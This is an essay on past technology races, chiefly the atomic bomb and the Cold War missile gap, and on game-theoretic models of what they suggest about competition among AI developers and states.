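# What past technology races can teach about competition to build advanced AI

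## What is a technology race, and why compare AI with past ones?

A technology race is a competition in which rivals hurry to develop a technology because each expects to gain from having it first or lose from having it late. The best-known example is the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany, and there were several more during the Cold War. Companies and governments are now competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and people often study past races to learn how that competition might go. They ask how rivals behave when each fears the other will succeed first, and whether anyone has managed to slow a race down.

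Much of this work comes from people who worry about the long-term future, and few of them are historians by training. In July 2020, Michael Aird's *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* listed ten subjects he hoped more people would study, from the collapse of societies to the survival of totalitarian regimes. Technology races are not among the ten headings. The closest are the fourth, on efforts to regulate or otherwise steer technology, and the fifth, on attempts to spread or contain nuclear weapons and other technologies. Under the fourth, Aird points readers to two works by "Grace", which he admits he has not properly read. He almost certainly means Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop. In 2015 she wrote a report on the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret.

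Aird complained that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had written fairly brief analyses of many of his topics without a background in history. He said readers had found these interesting and had "possibly made big decisions based on them", but nobody had followed up with anything deeper. He noted exceptions, including AI Impacts' research on sudden jumps in technological progress. He also warned that he had no real background in academic history himself and had written the list quickly. In the comments, Jamie Harris, who wrote historical case studies for the Sentience Institute, added that such studies tend to give weak evidence on many strategic questions at once, so they should shift a reader's views on several questions but will seldom settle one.

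### Races, arms races and people who are merely racing

An arms race is a competition between states to build up weapons, which makes it narrower than a technology race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) distinguishes stockpiling existing weapons from pursuing a new technology, because the dangers differ. The main risks of stockpiling are war and wasted money. Developing a new technology may itself cause a disaster that harms everybody, and each state can reduce that risk by accepting slower progress.

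For AI, most scholars now prefer the wider term "technology race" to "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy. An arms race in military uses of AI could still occur within the larger competition.

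The choice of words matters because the term "arms race" usually comes with an argument against slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's version. He argued that if people who worry about safety try to slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and someone more reckless will build advanced AI first.

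Grace argued in a 2023 essay for *Time* that AI lacks the structure of a classic arms race, in which both sides spend heavily on weapons without gaining on each other, but whichever side stops will lose. In that kind of race, either side could at least in theory pull ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying is bad for everyone, including the side that hurried. She wrote that whether racing makes sense depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's precautions protect the others, whether coming second means a small loss or a catastrophe, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up.

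People who heard this tended to reply that the companies are clearly racing and say so themselves. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, agrees that they are, but distinguishes what people do from what their incentives reward. Champions who play chess where every prize is for checkers are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, many people may be building AI as fast as they can without being in a game where speed is the best selfish move. This matters to her because people use "we must win the race" to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals whom everyone presumes to be immovable. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race. She compares the situation to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without anyone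 knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

Grace's question is whether the prize is worth winning, which is separate from whether a rival is close to winning it. In a mistaken race, one side races against a rival who is not trying or is far behind. A government could be right that its rival is close and still be wrong to hurry, if the prize would harm whoever won it. It could also be right about the prize and wrong about the rival.

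### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the expected result of racing depends on the danger. Two rivals each choose to build a technology fast or slowly. If only one goes fast, it wins; otherwise each has an even chance. The winner gets 100 and the loser 20. Slow building is safe, but if either side goes fast, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with −100 instead. If p = 0.1, a side that goes fast alone can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80.

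| Chance of disaster | Both slow | One fast, one slow | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 60 each | 80 to the fast side, 8 to the slow | 44 each |
| p = 0.3 | 60 each | 40 to the fast side, −16 to the slow | 12 each |

At p = 0.1, each side does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Going fast yields 80 instead of 60 against a slow rival, and 44 instead of 8 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 44 each, though each would have got 60 if both had gone slowly. This is the trap people mean when they speak of an arms race.

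At p = 0.3, the trap has become a problem of trust. A side does better by going slow if its rival is slow (60 versus 40), but it still does better by going fast if its rival is fast (12 versus −16). Once both sides are going slow, or both are going fast, neither gains by switching alone, so what each side does depends on what it expects of the other. The change comes at p = 0.2, where going fast against a slow rival is worth exactly 60, the same as going slow.

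This result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one side hurries or both do, so a side that faces a fast rival adds no risk by hurrying too. If instead each fast builder brings its own separate chance of disaster, then at p = 0.3 two fast builders face a 51 per cent chance of disaster and each can expect about −22. A side that stays slow against a fast rival can expect −16. Staying slow is then the better choice even against a fast rival, as it is for any p above 0.25. Anyone who says "they will build it anyway" is assuming, usually without noticing, that a second builder adds little to the danger.

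### What formal models add

Published models give opposite results on this point. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even an enormous shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing, because it cancels out when each side compares moving with waiting. The same happens in the first version of the example above, where both options carry the same expected loss from disaster against a fast rival, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice.

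Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a more hopeful result. Their two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the risk grows with the gap. Of racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, either can be stable in a middle range, and only restraint is stable when the hazard is high. In the example with separate dangers, the cutoffs between these ranges are 0.2 and 0.25. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, since a firm that breaks restraint can then build a longer lead before the other responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

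*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing towards it, where racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both race if they rate the cost of losing control low enough, and both pause if they rate it high enough. Between those levels, the situation closely resembles the p = 0.3 case in some cases, while in others the leader pauses and the laggard gambles on overtaking. A mutual pause is easier to keep when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. The states are most tempted to race when they are level.

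That last finding is common in this literature but less general than it sounds. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues built, each state divides its effort between safety and performance, and better performance raises its chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With d = 0.1, that chance is about 52 per cent when m is 1 and over 99 per cent when m is 50. States cut safety sharply when they learn they are close, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. On balance, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive.

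A close race can even be safer than an uneven one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning anyway, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. A historian testing this needs to know how much each side feared the other's victory, as well as how far apart they were.

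According to the same work, when rivals are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer may tempt them to use it, which can cancel or reverse the benefit. In the worked example, suppose both sides are going slowly at p = 0.3, with no risk of disaster, and researchers then halve p to 0.15. Going fast alone is now worth 70 instead of 40, which is more than the 60 from mutual caution. Both sides therefore speed up, each can expect 36, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent. But if both sides had already been going fast at p = 0.3, the same discovery would have halved the risk, so safety research is not harmful in general.

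Racing dynamics are the pressures that make competitors move faster and take more risk than they would without a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how large they could be for three AI companies. In its model, the companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. One company acting alone would achieve much less, because the others would slow only part of the way. However, Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario, and set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make the companies choose that speed. Because the calculation assumes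 that rivalry drives the pace, it is poor evidence for that claim, though it is a good guide to what follows if the claim is true.

### What an analogy can do

The models depend on numbers that nobody can measure in advance, which is one reason to study what rivals did in the past. The most common comparison is with nuclear technology. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that said too little about a nuclear case or made no recommendations, checked reference lists for others, and ended with 43 works. They cover the early years of the technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules.

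Those works repeatedly discuss the differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, made from materials that inspectors can count, and states controlled them from early on. AI has uses everywhere, consists largely of software that is hard to monitor, and comes mainly from private companies. It also changes faster, and governments don't share a sense of its danger comparable to the one they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

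Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful in three ways, because none of them requires the two cases to match closely. First, it provides vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to describe a world in which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Second, it provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and some scholars conclude that rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's advantage. Third, it can widen the range of policies that people will discuss, since officials once seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

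This is a fair defence of a modest claim. A work that dismissed the comparison outright is unlikely to have met Hatz's criteria, so her 43 works show how scholars use the analogy, but not that it improves their judgement. In several of them, scholars admit the basic weakness that there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it.

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models for scientific research. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project was a sprint project, meaning one that spends very heavily for a few years to reach one technical goal.

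Joseph Martin and Marta Halina had answered earlier comparisons of this kind in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, from about 2019. They argued that people who invoke the Manhattan Project borrow its authority and reputation for success, and that the comparison then limits how everyone thinks about the problem. The project began with most of the physics done and a sharply defined task, so everyone knew after the first test that it had worked. War and emigration had gathered an unusual share of the world's experts in one country, and the government could put them all to work on one goal. The government spent $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars.

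Some of this is now out of date. Martin and Halina thought no AI project came near such sums, but Alibaba's chief executive has since announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, as Roussel and colleagues note. Developers have also made great progress by spending heavily without an agreed theory of intelligence, which weakens the objection that the science must come first. The point about a defined task has held up better, and it clearly applies to the Genesis Mission, which is meant to serve many sciences and has no single test of success.

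Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison because it grew piecemeal, began in private hands, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. That fits the spread of AI through an economy, but it is much less useful for understanding how frightened rivals behave. The Manhattan Project remains the obvious comparison for that. Its scientists worked as they did because they feared a German bomb, though Martin and Halina point out that Germany was nowhere near having one by the end of the war.

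## What does the race to build the atomic bomb show?

Five powers worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only the United States had one when the war ended. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the five programmes as close to a natural experiment because each tried to solve the same problem at the same time.

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy along with more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is much easier to separate, but it has to be made in a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs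 a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei.

| Country | Government commitment | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small from 1939, very large from September 1942 | Three slow years under a badly run committee |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Too little industry to spare in wartime |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939, cut back in 1942 | Wrong result for graphite, poor reactor layout, scientists driven abroad |
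| Soviet Union | Official from 1939, cut back in 1941, revived in 1943 | German invasion, little uranium, wrong assumption about reactors |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Little uranium |

Several of these obstacles were mistakes that nobody rechecked. British and German physicists each measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and decided it would not work as a moderator. In the United States, Leó Szilárd and the graphite suppliers identified the harmful impurity as boron and dealt with it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Americans later told the British about their mistake, but the Germans never discovered their own, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

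Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but assumed the uranium had to be mixed evenly through it, which made a reactor look impossible without enriched uranium. The Americans spent two years considering a slow-neutron bomb, which would have fizzled, until the British explained the problem. Ord points out that none of these steps was very hard. Programs were set back because they got a step wrong once and never tried it again.

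The historian Alex Wellerstein gives technical errors less weight in explaining why Germany didn't build a bomb. In 1942 German Army Ordnance estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which he calls spot-on in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (2016). He finds it more interesting to ask why the Americans built a bomb at all, since everyone else who looked at the problem decided against a full effort.

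Money was a large part of how the Americans built the bomb. By the end of August 1945 the programme had cost $1.83 billion. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, and the workforce peaked that June at about 125,000. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost, while the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee accounted for 60 per cent. The budget allowed managers to pursue every promising method at once, and the Americans dropped a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb within three days of each other. Yet the programme cost no more than nine days of American war spending. Germany spent more than that on its V-2 rockets, so Ord doubts that a lack of industry would have stopped Germany from building a bomb.

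### Was Germany racing?

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the Manhattan Project was a mistaken race, and the dates support him well. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in mid-1942. Research then passed to nine separate institutes and turned towards building a reactor (DW, *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*). The American sprint began that September, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the work received top priority. President Franklin Roosevelt had approved a larger effort in October 1941, before Germany's decision, but the United States spent nearly all the money after it.

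Belfield gives three reasons for the German choice. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were scarce. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that fission would set the atmosphere alight.

The first two fit Wellerstein's account, in which the Germans judged that a bomb was not worth the risk and expense. He adds that the physicists feared promising too much, that Germany had nobody like Groves to force the work through, and that the Germans did not fear an Allied bomb as the Allies feared a German one. Another historian, Mark Walker, is the bluntest, saying in The Velvet Rocket's *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009) that Germany's leaders "did not really try". Wellerstein warns that almost every historian of the subject ranks the causes differently.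 Few of them believe that Heisenberg sabotaged the work, though some of his colleagues' later remarks suggested he did.

Belfield's third reason, that the danger of a runaway chain reaction affected the decision, is much weaker. The evidence is thin and comes from Speer's later recollection, which Ord quotes. Speer wrote that Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction might run out of control, and that Hitler disliked the thought. But he also wrote that Hitler already saw little benefit in the matter and sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

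The Allies knew none of this in 1942. American scientists believed that Germany was well ahead, and they had some reason to. Fission was a German discovery, and by April 1942 German physicists had built a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Groves later defended planning for the worst, saying that "any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

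American efforts to find out more started late. Scientists began by questioning their own contacts in Europe and learned little they could use, according to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), a history of American atomic intelligence. Groves took over the work in the summer of 1943. A little more than a year later, his investigators found strong evidence that Germany was far behind and would not have a bomb before the war ended. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the mission that followed Allied troops into Europe, had reached that conclusion by November 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The mission got final confirmation when it captured the German laboratories and scientists. This may be why Preston (2017), in a student thesis, dates Allied certainty to shortly before Germany surrendered.

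Some people think the Allies could have known much sooner. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that by summer 1942 an informant had told the British that Norway's heavy water was going to a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. These destinations suggested small experiments, but the British did not pass the information on. The news probably would not have settled much, because American reactor research was also still experimental that summer, just before the project grew enormously.

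The Americans began at least one new line of weapons research because they didn't know how far Germany had progressed. After their first reactor worked in December 1942, they worried that Germany might have had one for years and could be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943, some of the leading physicists were working out which isotopes would make the best poison for their own side to use. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

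More information would not necessarily have slowed the race. Ord notes that better intelligence before 1942 would probably have made the Americans hurry, because the German programme was still active. If Germany had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were about to do, it would very likely have expanded its own programme. It would have helped if the Americans had learned that Germany had decided not to expand its programme, without Germany learning of the American plans.

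### Why the project continued

Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Britain, explained that the idea of the bomb was fairly obvious and that some German had probably had it too. What happened after 1944 is harder to defend, because the project's original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had gone.

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in autumn 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from telling the others why. Pablo, a commenter on Belfield's essay, objected that the other scientists had the same information as Rotblat. He drew a separate warning that people who have invested heavily in a project may carry on after learning that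 the race is over. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

Meanwhile, the bomb's purpose had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to first use against Japan, according to Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes. The United States had never seriously feared a Japanese bomb. Houghton says that American intelligence thought Japan lacked the materials, the industry and enough qualified scientists to build one.

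Some scientists tried to change course. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race after the war. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Winston Churchill secretly decided to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before telling Japan the full terms of surrender and giving it a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman, and American bombers attacked Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

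Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco (2022), reviewing their study in *Linkpost*, accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. Belfield draws nearly the opposite lesson and urges scientists not to give up their power too easily. Both have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of power. Mass resignations could have hurt the project badly because the government needed physicists to build the bomb, but it did not need their advice on how to use the bomb.

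### Did scientists bring the bomb forward by a decade?

Belfield's boldest claim is that the scientists' advocacy and work plausibly brought nuclear weapons forward by "perhaps a decade". He starts with the August 1939 letter in which Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. He argues that if the United States had not rushed to build the bomb during the war, it would have struggled to justify the expense afterwards, and nuclear weapons might have arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953, when agreement to control them might have been easier.

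Grace's 2015 report on Szilárd casts doubt on how much the letter to Roosevelt sped up work on the bomb. She examined whether Szilárd had predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced its dangers, as the common story claims, and whether the story held lessons for AI and other technologies. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the report. MIRI's *New report* summarises it in five conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. One is that the letter alerted Roosevelt and led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

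Wellerstein goes further in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Grace published as part of the same research. He doubts that the letter made much difference to when the bomb arrived. The committee paid for modest experiments, and some other part of the government would probably have set up something similar. By about 1941, the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

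The British changed the Americans' minds about the bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, whereas an earlier published estimate had run to tons. Their memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and convinced Ernest Lawrence, one of the most influential American physicists, that a bomb was practical. Vannevar Bush, who ran much of the government's wartime research, then took control of the work from Briggs's committee and pushed for a full programme.

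Scientists hastened the development of the bomb, but Belfield's account gives too much credit to the wrong ones. Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant mattered more than Einstein, and Belfield himself says in the comments that the Americans did little until Oliphant's visit.

A ten-year delay is harder to defend. A peacetime government could have spent far less than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, because it would not have needed to pay for every method at once. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The Soviet Union might also have built a bomb without an American one to copy. Belfield attributes its quick success in 1949 to "immense espionage", but Ord reports that spying is usually estimated to have saved one or two years. Those estimates, however, concern a Soviet programme that also had Hiroshima as proof that a bomb would work. Without the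 wartime sprint, a delay of several years seems likely. Ten years is possible, but Belfield offers no calculation that favours it over five.

### Szilárd's attempt at secrecy

Grace also drew conclusions about Szilárd's foresight and his efforts to keep fission research secret. She found that he correctly predicted that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one could be thousands of times as strong as any then in use, and that such bombs might matter in the war with Germany.

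Szilárd patented the chain reaction in 1934 and had the patent kept secret. Grace could not tell whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, but found that the patent did neither. Wellerstein, who calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", thinks he wanted official attention. The British had reason to ignore him, since nobody yet knew of a nuclear reaction that would do what the patent required, and Szilárd had the wrong kind of reaction in mind.

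Szilárd's campaign against publication did better. After the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in several countries to keep quiet about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi thought Szilárd's fears too speculative, but in March 1939 he agreed to abide by a majority vote, which went against publishing. American, British and Danish scientists agreed to hold back. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and that spring his team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. According to Grace, the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, and Szilárd's effort largely ended.

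One refusal was enough to break the agreement, though it might not have lasted long anyway. Within about a week of fission becoming public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction. Ord uses the episode to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when any one person can release something dangerous, the person most optimistic about the effects decides for everyone. The vote in New York avoided this among those present, but Joliot-Curie did not take part.

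Secrecy did survive in other forms. In 1940 Szilárd persuaded Fermi not to publish his graphite measurements and another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a paper on what became the plutonium route to the bomb. Wellerstein thinks the campaign's lasting effect was a system for screening physics papers, which the government and then the army took over.

Grace also concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany fell behind for unrelated reasons. The graphite story supports her caution, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

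### Spies and the value of knowing it could be done

Wartime secrecy worked well against Germany. In August 1945 the British told ten captured German scientists about Hiroshima and secretly recorded their reactions. Heisenberg at first doubted the news, suggesting that some American dilettante had bluffed his own government. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, concludes that if Germany had any intelligence about the project, it never reached several of the country's top scientists. As late as February 1945, someone in Germany was asking an agent basic questions about heavy water, unaware that the Americans had already built huge graphite reactors. American secrecy was only partly responsible for this ignorance, because the Germans assumed they were ahead and made little effort to find out what the Americans were doing.

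The Soviet Union spied intensively on British and American work on the bomb. John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw its findings. In 1943 spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed design for the plutonium bomb.

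Efforts to keep the bomb project secret sometimes revealed information about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody abroad was publishing on fission and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940, but Wellerstein names Flerov and says he drew his inference from the lack of citations to his own work. Three days after the Nagasaki bombing, the Americans released an official history of the project. They deleted a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the editions and found the deletion.

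The most valuable secret may have been that a bomb was possible. Before 1945, any government that tried to build one risked spending a fortune for nothing, and nobody could say how much it would cost. The MAUD committee put the cost of a uranium plant at less than a fortieth of what the Americans ended up paying, and Bush's late 1942 estimate for the whole project was a fifth of the final bill. Hiroshima showed that such a project could succeed, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

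Ord concludes from the spying that AI safety research has to proceed alongside capabilities research. Some people have proposed developing more powerful AI first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. But if a developer's key ideas leak within two months to two years, as they did from the British and American programmes, its rivals will be close behind and it will have almost no time for safety. Ord recognises the objection that the Soviet success depended on unusual advantages, including established spy networks and many foreign sympathisers, but he still expects spying to be hard to stop.

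His conclusion is sensible, but the bomb supports it less strongly than he suggests. Ideas leaked within two years, yet the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, partly because the Soviet Union had little uranium and had to build the plants. Stolen ideas eliminate a lead only if the thief can use them quickly. A simpler argument for starting safety work early, which doesn't depend on spies, is that a developer cannot be sure how long its lead will last.

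### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicists had to answer one safety question before the first test. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, working with Oppenheimer's group on early bomb designs, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything previously seen on Earth. He wondered whether it might set off a worldwide fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans.

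Not everyone in the group took the possibility of a runaway reaction seriously, but Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about it. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller had used very pessimistic assumptions.

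Ord credits the scientists for checking, but he is uneasy about how they did it. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently and a "red team" could have looked for the strongest reasons to stop.

Ord also compares the 1942 calculation with a later mistake. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. These scientists had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than the 1942 group. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the 1942 calculation should have been below 1 per cent, but the Castle Bravo mistake makes him doubt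 that it was.

The two calculations differed somewhat, because predicting the size of an explosion requires a good central estimate, while showing that something cannot happen allows a wide margin for error. But that margin helps only if the physicists have accounted for all the relevant reactions, and at Castle Bravo they had wrongly dismissed one.

The episode is somewhat encouraging about safety under time pressure. Scientists who believed they were racing Hitler stopped to ask whether their work might kill everyone, and Compton, by his own recollection, was willing to lose the war over it. However, they quickly got an answer that let them continue. They never had to choose between a long delay and a small remaining risk, the choice in which fear of a German bomb would have mattered most.

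## In other races, was the rival real, and what did the leader gain?

In the late 1950s American experts again wrongly believed they were losing a race to a totalitarian rival. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit that October. A month later the Gaither Report, written by an expert panel, warned the American government of a "missile gap". This is the second mistaken race Belfield describes in *Are you really in a race?*.

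### The missile gap

The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the 1960s. They thought a crash effort could produce the first several hundred as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He and his colleagues feared that a surprise attack would destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. He and another analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect.

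In 1961 a new intelligence estimate reported four Soviet missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged earlier overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg took the new figure to mean that the Soviet Union had passed up the only years in which it could have built a force able to disarm the United States, and he began to doubt that it was determined to conquer the world.

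These numbers come from Ellsberg's memoir, and the four missiles were the ones analysts had found, so there may have been more. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis by a US Air Force intelligence officer, also describes large overestimates of Soviet forces, but gives no counts. In 1954 American intelligence admitted that it had no firm current information on what guided missiles the Soviets were developing.

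Belfield estimates that the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of American missiles by around five years. That is plausible for stockpiling but less so for development, because the United States had already tried and failed to launch such a missile in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report. American missile programmes were also more advanced than anything Sputnik demonstrated, according to *Tech-Politik*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on discussions with five historians.

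Learning the truth did not end the build-up. The new estimate was classified above Top Secret, so few people could use it to argue for restraint. In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, signalled to the Soviets in a speech that Washington knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany four days earlier, and the Soviets saw the speech as a deliberately humiliating response. Belfield links it to the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, and possibly to the Cuban missile crisis. The first link is doubtful, since a test of that size takes more than nine days to prepare, but the episode shows that correcting a mistake in public can be risky.

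### Mistakes in both directions

Belfield adds two shorter cases. Between 1954 and 1957, American estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 of their M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. Comparing one Soviet model with the whole American fleet exaggerates the difference, but Brow agrees that the estimates were too high and says that photographs from the U-2 spy plane helped lower them.

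In the other case, the Soviet Union made the mistake. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and they secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield says this belief only partly explains the programme, because the officials and institutes working on it also lobbied for its growth. Still, Nixon's announcement was public and the Soviets did not believe it, so more information of the same kind would not have corrected their mistake.

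Governments have also underestimated their rivals. General Groves believed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last at least twenty years. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skills to come close to matching the American achievement, but it tested a bomb the next year. When President Truman was deciding whether to build the hydrogen bomb, he asked if the Soviets could build one too. When told they could, he said "we have no choice". The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, though a weaker one, nine months after the first American test. Brow cites Truman's decision as an example of how overestimates shaped policy, but his own dates suggest that Truman did not overestimate the Soviets.

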